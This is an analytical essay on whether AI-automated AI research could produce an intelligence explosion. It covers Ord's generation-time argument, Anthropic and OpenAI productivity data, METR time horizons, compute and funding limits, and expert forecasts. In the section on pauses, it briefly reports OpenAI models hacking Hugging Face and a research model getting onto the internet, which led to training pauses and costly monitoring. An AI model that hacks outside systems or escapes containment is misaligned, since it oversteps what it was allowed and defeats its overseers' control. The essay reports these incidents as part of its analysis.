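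Outsiders can't easily tell whether the loop can sustain itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz regrets that the removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks. He still thinks the report shows that progress has sped up, because the acceleration is clear once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. He is probably right about the speedup, but readers would need the missing analysis to judge how long it could last.

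### Why a vertical asymptote needs ever shorter generations

In Jones's model, once AI does all the research, any exponent above 1 makes growth approach a vertical asymptote. Ord shows that this happens partly because the model treats progress as continuous. But developers improve AI in steps, each lasting one generation time, in which they design a system, train it and then use it to help design the next one.

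If each generation of AI takes a year to develop, only ten generations fit into a decade. Ten finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one, however large each one is. Growth could still be much faster than exponential, but it would not become infinite in a finite time. The same is true if generations get shorter but never shorter than, say, a week.

Ord proves that a vertical asymptote requires two things:

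- The generation times must shrink so quickly that an infinite number of them adds up to a finite length of time.
- The improvements must add up to more than any finite amount.

Progress reaches an asymptote only if the generation times add up to a finite total, and shrinking toward zero doesn't guarantee that. If generations last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total grows without limit, so there is no asymptote. With times of 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total never exceeds two years, and there is an asymptote even if every generation brings only the same small gain.

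In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an earlier version of Chalmers's example, in which computers reach infinite speed after four years. This happens because each doubling of speed halves the time the next generation takes. If the first doubling still took two years but the AI researchers could never finish a generation in less than three months, they would reach that limit after 45 months. Computing speed would then double every three months. Computers would get 16 times faster every year, but their speed would never become infinite.

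Ord considers a lower limit of this kind very likely. A new method of pretraining takes months to develop and use, and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. An AI agent can rewrite the software that connects it to its tools in seconds, but that software accounts for only a small part of its capability. Repeated rewrites would soon exhaust the available gains unless the underlying model also improved.

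A curve can therefore accelerate for a while without heading for infinity. Ord describes a plausible course for an intelligence explosion:

1. People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI does more and more of the research. Generation times fall, and growth is faster than exponential.
3. Generation times reach their lower limit. Growth is exponential again, but at a much faster machine pace.
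4. Capability approaches a ceiling, and growth levels off.

An intelligence explosion could level off far below the greatest intelligence that is physically possible. The limit might come from silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, so explosions that began with different technology could end at different levels.

METR's findings at Anthropic are consistent with the second of these stages, but they can't show how far it will go. According to Ord, no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out that growth is heading for a vertical asymptote, because that depends on how the process behaves later. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow faster than exponentially but never reach an asymptote. A loop strength above 1 would still be limited evidence of an explosion. Ord therefore suggests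 that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, which would help show how much faster progress could become.

The measure of capability matters too. An AI system could in theory reach an infinite time horizon by learning to do every kind of task in METR's tests without error, but it might still be bad at learning new skills or at work that the tests don't cover.

Ord's result makes infinite growth look much less likely, but he warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up could make progress dangerously fast.

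## How much AI research AI can already do

The least certain number in these calculations is how much AI adds to research. Anthropic and OpenAI published many figures in 2026, and some seem to contradict one another. In March, Anthropic's staff thought AI had multiplied their output by four, and in the autumn they thought it was about 12. Yet in August the company didn't believe AI had even doubled the speed of its research. The figures differ partly because they measure different parts of the work.

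Epoch AI divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running the experiments, analysing the results and communicating them. AI now builds much of the code and datasets but has much less of a role in deciding what to work on. Lines of code are among the easiest things to measure, and Epoch AI warns in its newsletter that the trends forecasters extend rely heavily on things that are easy to measure.

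### Code and productivity

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The company counts the lines in its production software that it can trace to Claude. This count probably understates Claude's share, because the tracking has gaps and people didn't write all the remaining lines by hand. Anthropic's leaders, who also count scripts and experimental code, have put the share at 90% or more.

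The share of code that Claude writes doesn't measure its share of the work. An engineer who explains a problem, rejects two of Claude's attempts and accepts the third has written none of the code, but the code wouldn't exist without them. Claude may also use more lines than a person would. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by summer 2026, though not all agreed.

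Some of the extra code is also for jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic wouldn't have assigned anyone to the job for that long, so the fixes didn't save it four years of work.

The March survey was designed to avoid this problem. In it, 130 research staff estimated how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Their estimate of about four times as much is therefore more relevant than the eightfold rise in code, but it depends on how well people can judge their own productivity.

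People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In 2025 METR ran a trial that randomly assigned whether experienced open-source programmers could use AI on each task. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use it, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, and a later METR study found a small speed-up. The misjudgement is still a reason to distrust surveys, and Anthropic itself expected the true gain in March to be somewhat below fourfold.

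METR (2026) was harsher about an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had used in its February risk report. It thought the results said little about the overall level of risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this assessment covers Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it doesn't apply to the March survey about Mythos Preview. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a lot before AI fully automates it. If that can happen, a survey finding that no AI can replace a researcher wouldn't be very reassuring.

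In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research as a whole was moving twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The survey could still be accurate, since people who get through four times as much work may still have to wait for experiments. METR later found a similar acceleration, 1.9-fold, but in the models' scores rather than the pace of research.

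### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. Anthropic is mostly in the upper half of the scale:

| Level | How people and AI divide the work |
|---|---|
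| AL3 | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction |
| AL4 | AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises |
| AL5 | AI identifies the problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution by itself |

Anthropic says Claude "leads" a task at AL4. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that the share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gave the starting point as 1% in March. By August, more than 90% of the work had reached AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

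Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. Both choices could distort the result. A researcher may settle a difficult question in a conversation that leaves no record, while an AI agent records nearly everything it does. A Claude model might also miss mistakes that another Claude model made, and so give it too much credit.

The 26% also doesn't mean people do 26% less work. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If those agents took on thousands of small jobs that people had always neglected, Claude's share would rise without researchers doing any less.

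Chan and colleagues describe the 26% as work that AI completed autonomously with only high-level human supervision. This description is a little stronger than the definition of AL4, under which AI does most of a task. The part left to a person may be the hardest. The rise since the spring is better evidence than the 26% itself, because many of the index's flaws would have affected the earlier figure too.

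### Contests between AI and researchers

AI's most impressive results come from tests with a fixed goal. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, and the program must still pass the same checks. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast.

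Anthropic warns against expecting a 52-fold speed-up in real training, because the result depends on how slow the original program was. But the test shows that Claude is far better than people at research work that has a clear goal and lets a computer measure every attempt.

Anthropic then gave its agents a less well-defined problem from AI safety, which was whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between how well the weak model did on its own and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing.

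The agents designed all their own experiments, which is an advance on speeding up a program they were given. But they worked about ten times as many hours as two people do in a normal week, and people chose the problem and the scoring method. Their solution also didn't carry over cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells.

Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic compared research decisions at 129 moments, which it deliberately picked because a researcher was about to take a wrong turn. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time. In the same test at 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged both tests.

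If the two kinds of moment were equally common, Claude's choice would be better about 42% of the time, but nobody knows how common each kind is. Claude could give a stuck researcher a valuable second opinion, but these results don't support leaving the decisions to it. The improvement since November 2025 is more encouraging for Anthropic, since it was measured on the same set of moments.

Outsiders have tested whether AI can complete a whole research project. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues instead gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, so that the agents couldn't find the answers online. The papers' authors rejected both of the agents' results.

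Two papers are a very small sample, and authors might judge an answer harshly if it differs from their own. But they know the question unusually well, so they may notice faults that workshop reviewers would miss. Workshops also usually accept preliminary work. The agents' failure here is compatible with their success at Anthropic, where they could tell from the score whether they were getting closer.

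### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

In September 2026, OpenAI announced an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much direction it may need, so a system that usually needed help could still meet it.

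OpenAI's researchers use agents a great deal. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI per day at the prices customers pay. Agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for each workday of human labour, although until June they had run for less total time than the human staff worked. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, running time measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full workday to the total.

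The company also sorted the agents' output by Epoch AI's phases of research. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. By August it had grown, along with technical help and experiment monitoring, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of the output. Measuring by output could understate planning, because a program takes thousands of words while a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence.

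Some of OpenAI's best evidence is that its researchers seem to ask each other for help less often. They posted fewer questions on one of the main internal channels for asking other teams for help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the traffic. Attendance fell at several teams' sessions for helping colleagues with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Agents seem to have taken over some of the help that colleagues used to give, and this evidence doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of their own productivity.

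OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at what researchers asked, and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. It excluded cases with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

By Naam's reading of OpenAI's chart, agents completed without help 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and 80% of those that would take roughly 15 minutes. The July result was similar to the average for the whole period. He concluded that AI was nowhere near conducting research by itself, which would require completing a long series of tasks that each take people weeks or months.

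The lack of a clear improvement in July is only weak evidence that the models had stopped improving. Researchers gave agents harder work as the year went on, and tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. If people hand over the easy tasks first, a better model can have the same success rate as its predecessor.

AI does much better in Anthropic's internal data. In May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended problems that staff gave it, up from about 26% six months earlier. Anthropic counted a session as a success only if Claude needed no corrections. When a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude took about two hours to find the setting responsible. Anthropic says this would normally take a person two or three days.

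These results don't show that Anthropic's models are better than OpenAI's. Anthropic sorted problems by how open-ended they were, so a vague question that takes ten minutes to answer could fall into its hardest group. A Claude model also judged the sessions. To compare their success rates, the two companies would have to use the same tasks and the same judge.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

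METR gives every model the same tasks, which makes its results easier to compare. It estimates a time horizon in four steps:

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long skilled people take to do each one.
2. An AI system attempts the tasks, usually several times each.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, on which the chance of success falls as the human time rises.
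4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon.

The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Anthropic gives this series from METR's results:

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 (March 2024) | About 4 minutes |
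| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | About an hour and a half |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | At least 16 hours |

The horizon grew about 180-fold in roughly two years, from the first of these models to the third. Anthropic says of the last result that Mythos Preview can "work for" at least 16 hours, which is misleading because 16 hours is the time a person would need for the tasks. The model might take much less.

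METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, it needs both shorter and longer tasks, including plenty that the model fails. Suppose METR had only ten tasks of about 16 hours, and these alone fixed the position of the curve relating success to task length. With the steepness that fits Mythos Preview, a model that solved five of them would have a horizon of 16 hours and a model that solved six would have a horizon of 26 hours, so one lucky success would look like several months of progress.

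So 16 hours is a lower bound. METR will need longer tasks to measure stronger models. These are expensive to make because skilled people have to spend days on each one to find out how long it takes.

### Why hours and minutes can both be right

A horizon of 16 hours on METR's tasks is 64 times as long as the 15 minutes that Naam found at OpenAI. Much of the difference arises because METR's best-known figure is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, while Naam's is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. At 80% success, Mythos Preview's horizon on METR's tasks was only about three hours.

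Those two points are enough to work out the rest of the curve, if 16 hours is the true value at 50%:

| Success rate | Longest task for Mythos Preview on this curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 95% | About 27 minutes |
| 99% | About 4 minutes |

The last two rows are calculated from the formula, not measured. They illustrate how a model could do some tasks that take a person two days and still be too unreliable to leave alone for half an hour of important work. Claude also succeeds less often on longer tasks in ordinary use, according to Anthropic's *Economic Research*.

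The success rate explains a factor of about five, which leaves a factor of 12 between three hours and 15 minutes. Naam puts this gap at 16 because he estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, has a time horizon of about four hours at 80% success. He based this estimate on the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Epoch's rule that every five points double the time horizon. He acknowledges that METR and OpenAI used different tasks, but thinks the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

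Several other differences could account for much of it. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and usually an automatic score. A researcher's request might depend on last week's failed experiment or an unwritten preference about how to organise the code. An agent that doesn't know about these can do competent work that the researcher has to reject. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Whitfill, Wu and others, which found that many AI-written code changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests would not have been merged into the real software.

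The two measures of human time also differ. The people METR times usually haven't worked on the project before, while an OpenAI researcher knows the company's code and might finish much faster. The same task could therefore count as two hours in METR's tests and 15 minutes at OpenAI.

OpenAI's researchers can also intervene whenever they like. Some do so because the agent has failed, but others may want to save time or have changed their minds. Naam's figure counts only successes without intervention, so it probably understates what the agents could have finished alone. METR's figure probably overstates how useful the agents would be in a real company, where the instructions are worse.

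For supervised research, METR's figure in hours may be the better guide, because an agent that succeeds half the time is useful if a person can quickly recognise its failures. The figure in minutes matters more for full automation. An agent that completes each task with 86% probability would finish a project of 20 consecutive tasks only about 5% of the time. At 99% per task, it would finish about 82% of the time. Agents that notice and correct their own mistakes would do better, so the ability to recover from errors could matter as much as the length of task they can do.

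### The trial that would decide the matter

The best evidence would come from a randomised trial of whole research projects inside an AI company. The company would take a large set of proposed projects and randomly assign each to researchers without AI, researchers with AI, or AI alone. Every project would get the same amount of compute for experiments. Judges who didn't know which group had done the work would measure how much each result improved the company's next model.

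Comparing the first two groups would show how much AI speeds up research, and the third would show how much of it AI can do without people. The trial would also measure the quality of ideas, which counts of code and agent-hours leave out. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose trials comparing humans and AI, but warn that these take much more effort than staff surveys or evaluations. They also suggest tracking how researchers spend their time and what share of research spending goes to capital instead of labour. Those figures are easier to collect, but spending on computers would also rise if a company merely ran larger experiments.

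Few researchers would now agree to work without AI for months, and METR has already had trouble recruiting people for shorter studies. A company could instead give its newest model to some teams and the previous model to others. This would measure how much research improves with each gain in capability, which Cunningham and colleagues had to infer from staff surveys. It wouldn't measure the total effect of AI. The trial would need many projects, because one lucky idea could affect the results more than the difference between the models.

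Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces. This would be more informative than the share of code that AI writes, but someone would have to decide who gets credit when a person asks the question and an AI system finds the answer.

Only AI companies have the staff, models and computers for this work. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and that existing benchmarks are not enough to measure or forecast it.

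## What could slow AI progress for years

Forecasters who extrapolate from AI trends assume that the conditions behind those trends will last. So far, companies have bought far more computing power every year, investors have paid for it, and governments have let companies use it. A change in any of these could delay an intelligence explosion by anywhere from a few weeks to several decades.

### How long computing power can keep growing

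The computing power used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The world's supply of AI computing power is growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips.

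The computing power used for training can grow faster than the world's supply of AI chips for a while if the leading companies take a larger share of those chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If their combined use grew 3.5 times a year while the world's supply grew 2.5 times, a 25% share would reach 100% in about four years. Other buyers would outbid them for some of the chips well before then.

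Companies have also been training each model for longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects this to stop around 2027, when training runs reach about nine months. A company planning a longer run would do better to start later, with newer chips and algorithms. Companies could still compensate by using more chips at once.

Getting more chips takes longer as the amounts increase, because at some point a company can't simply buy what already exists. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives these estimates:

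| What has to happen | Size of the investment in computing | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| A company rents chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| It buys chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| It builds a data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| It builds a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A chipmaker upgrades a factory | About $30 billion | 2 years |
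| A chipmaker builds a new advanced factory | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once, since it could be a waste. They will probably pay for a smaller one, see whether the resulting AI earns money, and then decide about the next. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase adds about a year to this cycle. At the growth rate of the time, an AI company would have had a trillion dollars' worth of computers around 2030, but the longer waits would delay that until about 2035.

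This slowdown hasn't shown up in the leading companies' spending. Epoch AI's forecast started from 2.2-fold yearly growth at OpenAI, but in November 2026 it found that OpenAI's spending on computing was tripling each year and Anthropic's was quadrupling. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Companies can also build data centres faster than usual, as xAI did when it completed its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

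Plans for the largest data centres show some sign of a short delay. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But in Epoch AI's list, no site overtakes xAI's Colossus 2, due in July 2026, until October 2027. By then the record would be more than six months behind its trend. An even larger site due that November would reduce the gap to two or three months.

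Chip production probably won't stop AI's growth before 2030. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, Epoch AI estimated that factories could make enough chips for a training run 5,000 to 300,000 times larger than GPT-4's. AI chips also need specialised memory, which only a few manufacturers make. Electricity is a more local problem. AI already uses tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, and large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. War could add to these delays, although Epoch AI thought in April 2026 that even a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail AI's expansion.

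### When the money runs out

Five companies, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, pay for much of this construction. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that their capital spending is growing about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations is growing about 23%. On those trends, capital spending would exceed operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. One year after that, the companies would need other sources of money for more than a quarter of their capital spending, and two years after, for nearly half.

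They can do that for some time, because most of them have large reserves and investors are still willing to lend. Alphabet has also raised $85 billion by selling shares. But the companies have less room for error than before. According to The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow*, the cash Amazon had left after capital spending fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, even though its operations brought in 30% more cash.

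The size of the economy eventually limits AI spending. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as the possibility that "we 'run out of GDP'". Analysts expected about $730 billion of AI capital spending in 2026. If that grew by 70% a year, it would pass $10 trillion in 2031, about a third of what the United States now produces in a year.

AI could raise the limit by making the economy grow fast enough to pay for more computers, but there is little sign of this yet. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but they still get most of their money from investors, so a loss of investor confidence could slow them long before they reach the limit GDP sets on their spending.

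The economic limit matters little to Clark's forecast for 2028, because spending could continue at this pace until then. It matters much more to anyone whose forecast of automated research in the mid-2030s depends on today's growth continuing.

### From less computing power to later dates

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a shortage of computing power would shift the forecasts. In its model, an AI system's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency improves according to Jones's equation, but with experiment compute in place of researchers. A company with less computing power therefore trains smaller models and also discovers fewer algorithmic improvements.

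Time horizons and OpenAI's computing power both grew at steady exponential rates up to 2025. Under the model's assumptions, this implies that:

future growth of time horizon = past growth of time horizon × (future growth of compute / past growth of compute)

This growth is exponential, so if the growth rate of compute halves, a time horizon that used to double every seven months will double every 14.

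Part of the model was tested on two families of AI models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but share the same algorithms. As training compute rose, time horizons rose at a similar rate in both families, as predicted. The gains may have tapered off for the largest models, which would make a slowdown in computing power hold back AI progress more.

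The forecast used OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, which implied that the company's computing power would grow more slowly from about 2028. AI would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it would reach that horizon seven years later than the simple trend suggests. More difficult milestones are delayed longer because AI would pass the easier ones while computing power was still growing quickly.

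The model's dates are already too late. Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take 3.4 more doublings. Even at 14 months per doubling, AI would reach that point in about spring 2030. The model also fits the recent trend badly, since time horizons have grown about twice as fast since 2024 without a matching acceleration in computing power. New training methods or AI's own help with research may explain the faster growth.

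Toby Ord expects progress to slow for a different reason: companies will get less out of each increase in computing power. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* (February 2026), he estimated that companies could increase the computing power for this about tenfold before it matched the amount used for pretraining, and then tenfold again. After that, further increases would cost as much as they do in pretraining. He therefore predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

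He also expected a slight slowdown in 2026, but METR found an acceleration at Anthropic. This is only weak evidence against him, because he still expected further gains that year.

Pretraining also faces a shortage of text. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a very large model trained in 2026 could use 400 trillion tokens, while Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, contained about 240 trillion before 2023. Companies can postpone the shortage by reusing the same text up to about five times with little loss, but another few years of fivefold growth would use up that extra supply too.

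### Whether better algorithms could make up for scarce chips

Whitfill and colleagues assume in their forecast that computing power is the main limit on discovering better algorithms. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out an explosion driven by software alone. When they add human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute still slows the growth of time horizons by about 45%.

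The delay is much smaller if algorithms can improve without more computing power. Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.5-fold, which is the paper's estimate. If the growth of compute halved but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, time horizons would grow only 28% more slowly. If compute stopped growing, their doubling time would lengthen from seven months to about 16. That would be a serious slowdown, but AI would still improve substantially every few years.

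Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which describes itself as a rough note, concludes that there is a good chance compute bottlenecks wouldn't prevent such an explosion. METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicts that limits on computing power will slow the growth of time horizons somewhat and that companies will partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. It also expects AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours, about where they are now.

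Companies are already getting more from their chips. In the year to November 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, according to Epoch AI, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. But customers' demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, so a company gives up revenue for every chip it assigns to its AI researchers.

Better algorithms are therefore most likely to prevent a long delay if AI can find them without ever larger experiments.

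### Pauses, politics and local opposition

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. After its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company also put its largest planned run on hold while smaller ones continued. It restarted the large run on August 28. It paused again in September after a research model got onto the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on October 1. Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks that summer.

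These pauses caused delays of weeks, but some of the new safeguards are a continuing burden. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run them. A company whose computing power grows 2.5-fold a year gains that much in about ten weeks. OpenAI also said that securing its systems had caused "great cost and delays" to research, without giving a figure.

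Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a longer delay. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called on companies and governments to coordinate the pace of development, which he hoped would provide "an extra year or two". That would give people considerably more time to prepare, but would move a forecast of 2028 only to 2029 or 2030. One company can't achieve this delay alone if its competitors carry on.

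The American government has refused to help slow AI progress. President Trump said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the agreement he signed with six technology companies that month is voluntary. But this could change, and Cunningham and colleagues think political barriers deserve more weight because Trump's administration reacted to Claude Mythos Preview despite its earlier hands-off approach.

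Local opposition has had more effect on construction. Protests led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Companies have cancelled $85 billion worth of projects in three years, but that is only about 12% of the AI capital spending analysts expected for 2026 alone. Companies can also build elsewhere, so opposition would have to spread much further to delay AI by years.

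### What a delay of decades would take

AI progress could slow for decades if AI disappointed investors before it could automate research. Training compute that grows fivefold each year increases about 3,000 times in five years. If budgets then stopped growing and chips delivered 40% more computing power per dollar each year, the next 3,000-fold increase would take about 24 years. The slowdown would last that long only if algorithms also improved slowly, because better algorithms would let developers reach the same AI abilities with far less computing power.

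Destroying chip factories probably wouldn't slow AI progress for much longer than a decade. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, so losing its factories would be a severe shock. But if a new factory takes four to five years to build, and the necessary equipment and expertise survive, the industry could recover within a decade or so.

A worldwide ban could last longer. It would have to last at least 20 years for a generation of enhanced children to grow up before AGI arrives. The United States and China would both have to enforce it through several changes of leadership, even though either could gain an advantage by cheating. They would also have to keep tightening it. If algorithmic efficiency continued to triple each year, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take only about 400 after five years. Inspectors can find a data centre that uses as much electricity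 as a city, but 400 chips could be hidden in an ordinary building. To last for decades, the ban would have to cover research into better algorithms as well as large training runs.

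## How far forecasts of the date can be trusted

Some of the best-known forecasts leave out the possibility of such a ban. In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), for example, the researchers gave every date on the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. A war or a long ban would make those dates too early, even if the researchers had judged the technology correctly.

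### What the groups forecast

AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. About 10% replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less there.

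The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (generalists with a strong record of predicting world events). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers answers from April and May 2026. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, updates its forecast dates continuously. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

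| Group | When they answered | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100 and, if it happens, a median of 2050 |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | April–May 2026 | The same event | 80% before 2100 and, if it happens, a median of 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, as reported by Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
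| The same survey | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2098 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | The first general AI system, with robotics included | October 2032 |
| Cybernews poll, as reported by Playtech | October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | 22% think it already exists, and another 44% expect it within five years |

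Different definitions explain some of the spread. The Cybernews definition is the loosest, and a fifth of Cybernews's respondents think AI has already met it. But definitions don't explain why the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a later date than AI Impacts' researchers gave for "every task". The institute counted only occupations that are mainly non-physical. Its AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, but only on 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and it may cost up to five times as much as the person. AI Impacts included physical work and required machines to be cheaper than people. The institute's target looks easier on the whole, and its experts answered 16 months after AI Impacts' researchers, when AI had progressed a great deal. Both are reasons to expect an earlier date from the institute's experts.

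*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that people disagree even when they use the same definition. Colleagues with similar training often draw very different conclusions from the same data. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) measured this disagreement on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. About half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, so knowing which expert to trust would still leave about half of the variation.

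Forecasts depend heavily on which experts are asked. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had watched one argument against rapid progress after another turn out to be false. A professor said that academics treat scepticism as a sign of competence. Companies can be biased, but so can academics, who risk looking like cranks if they take an intelligence explosion seriously.

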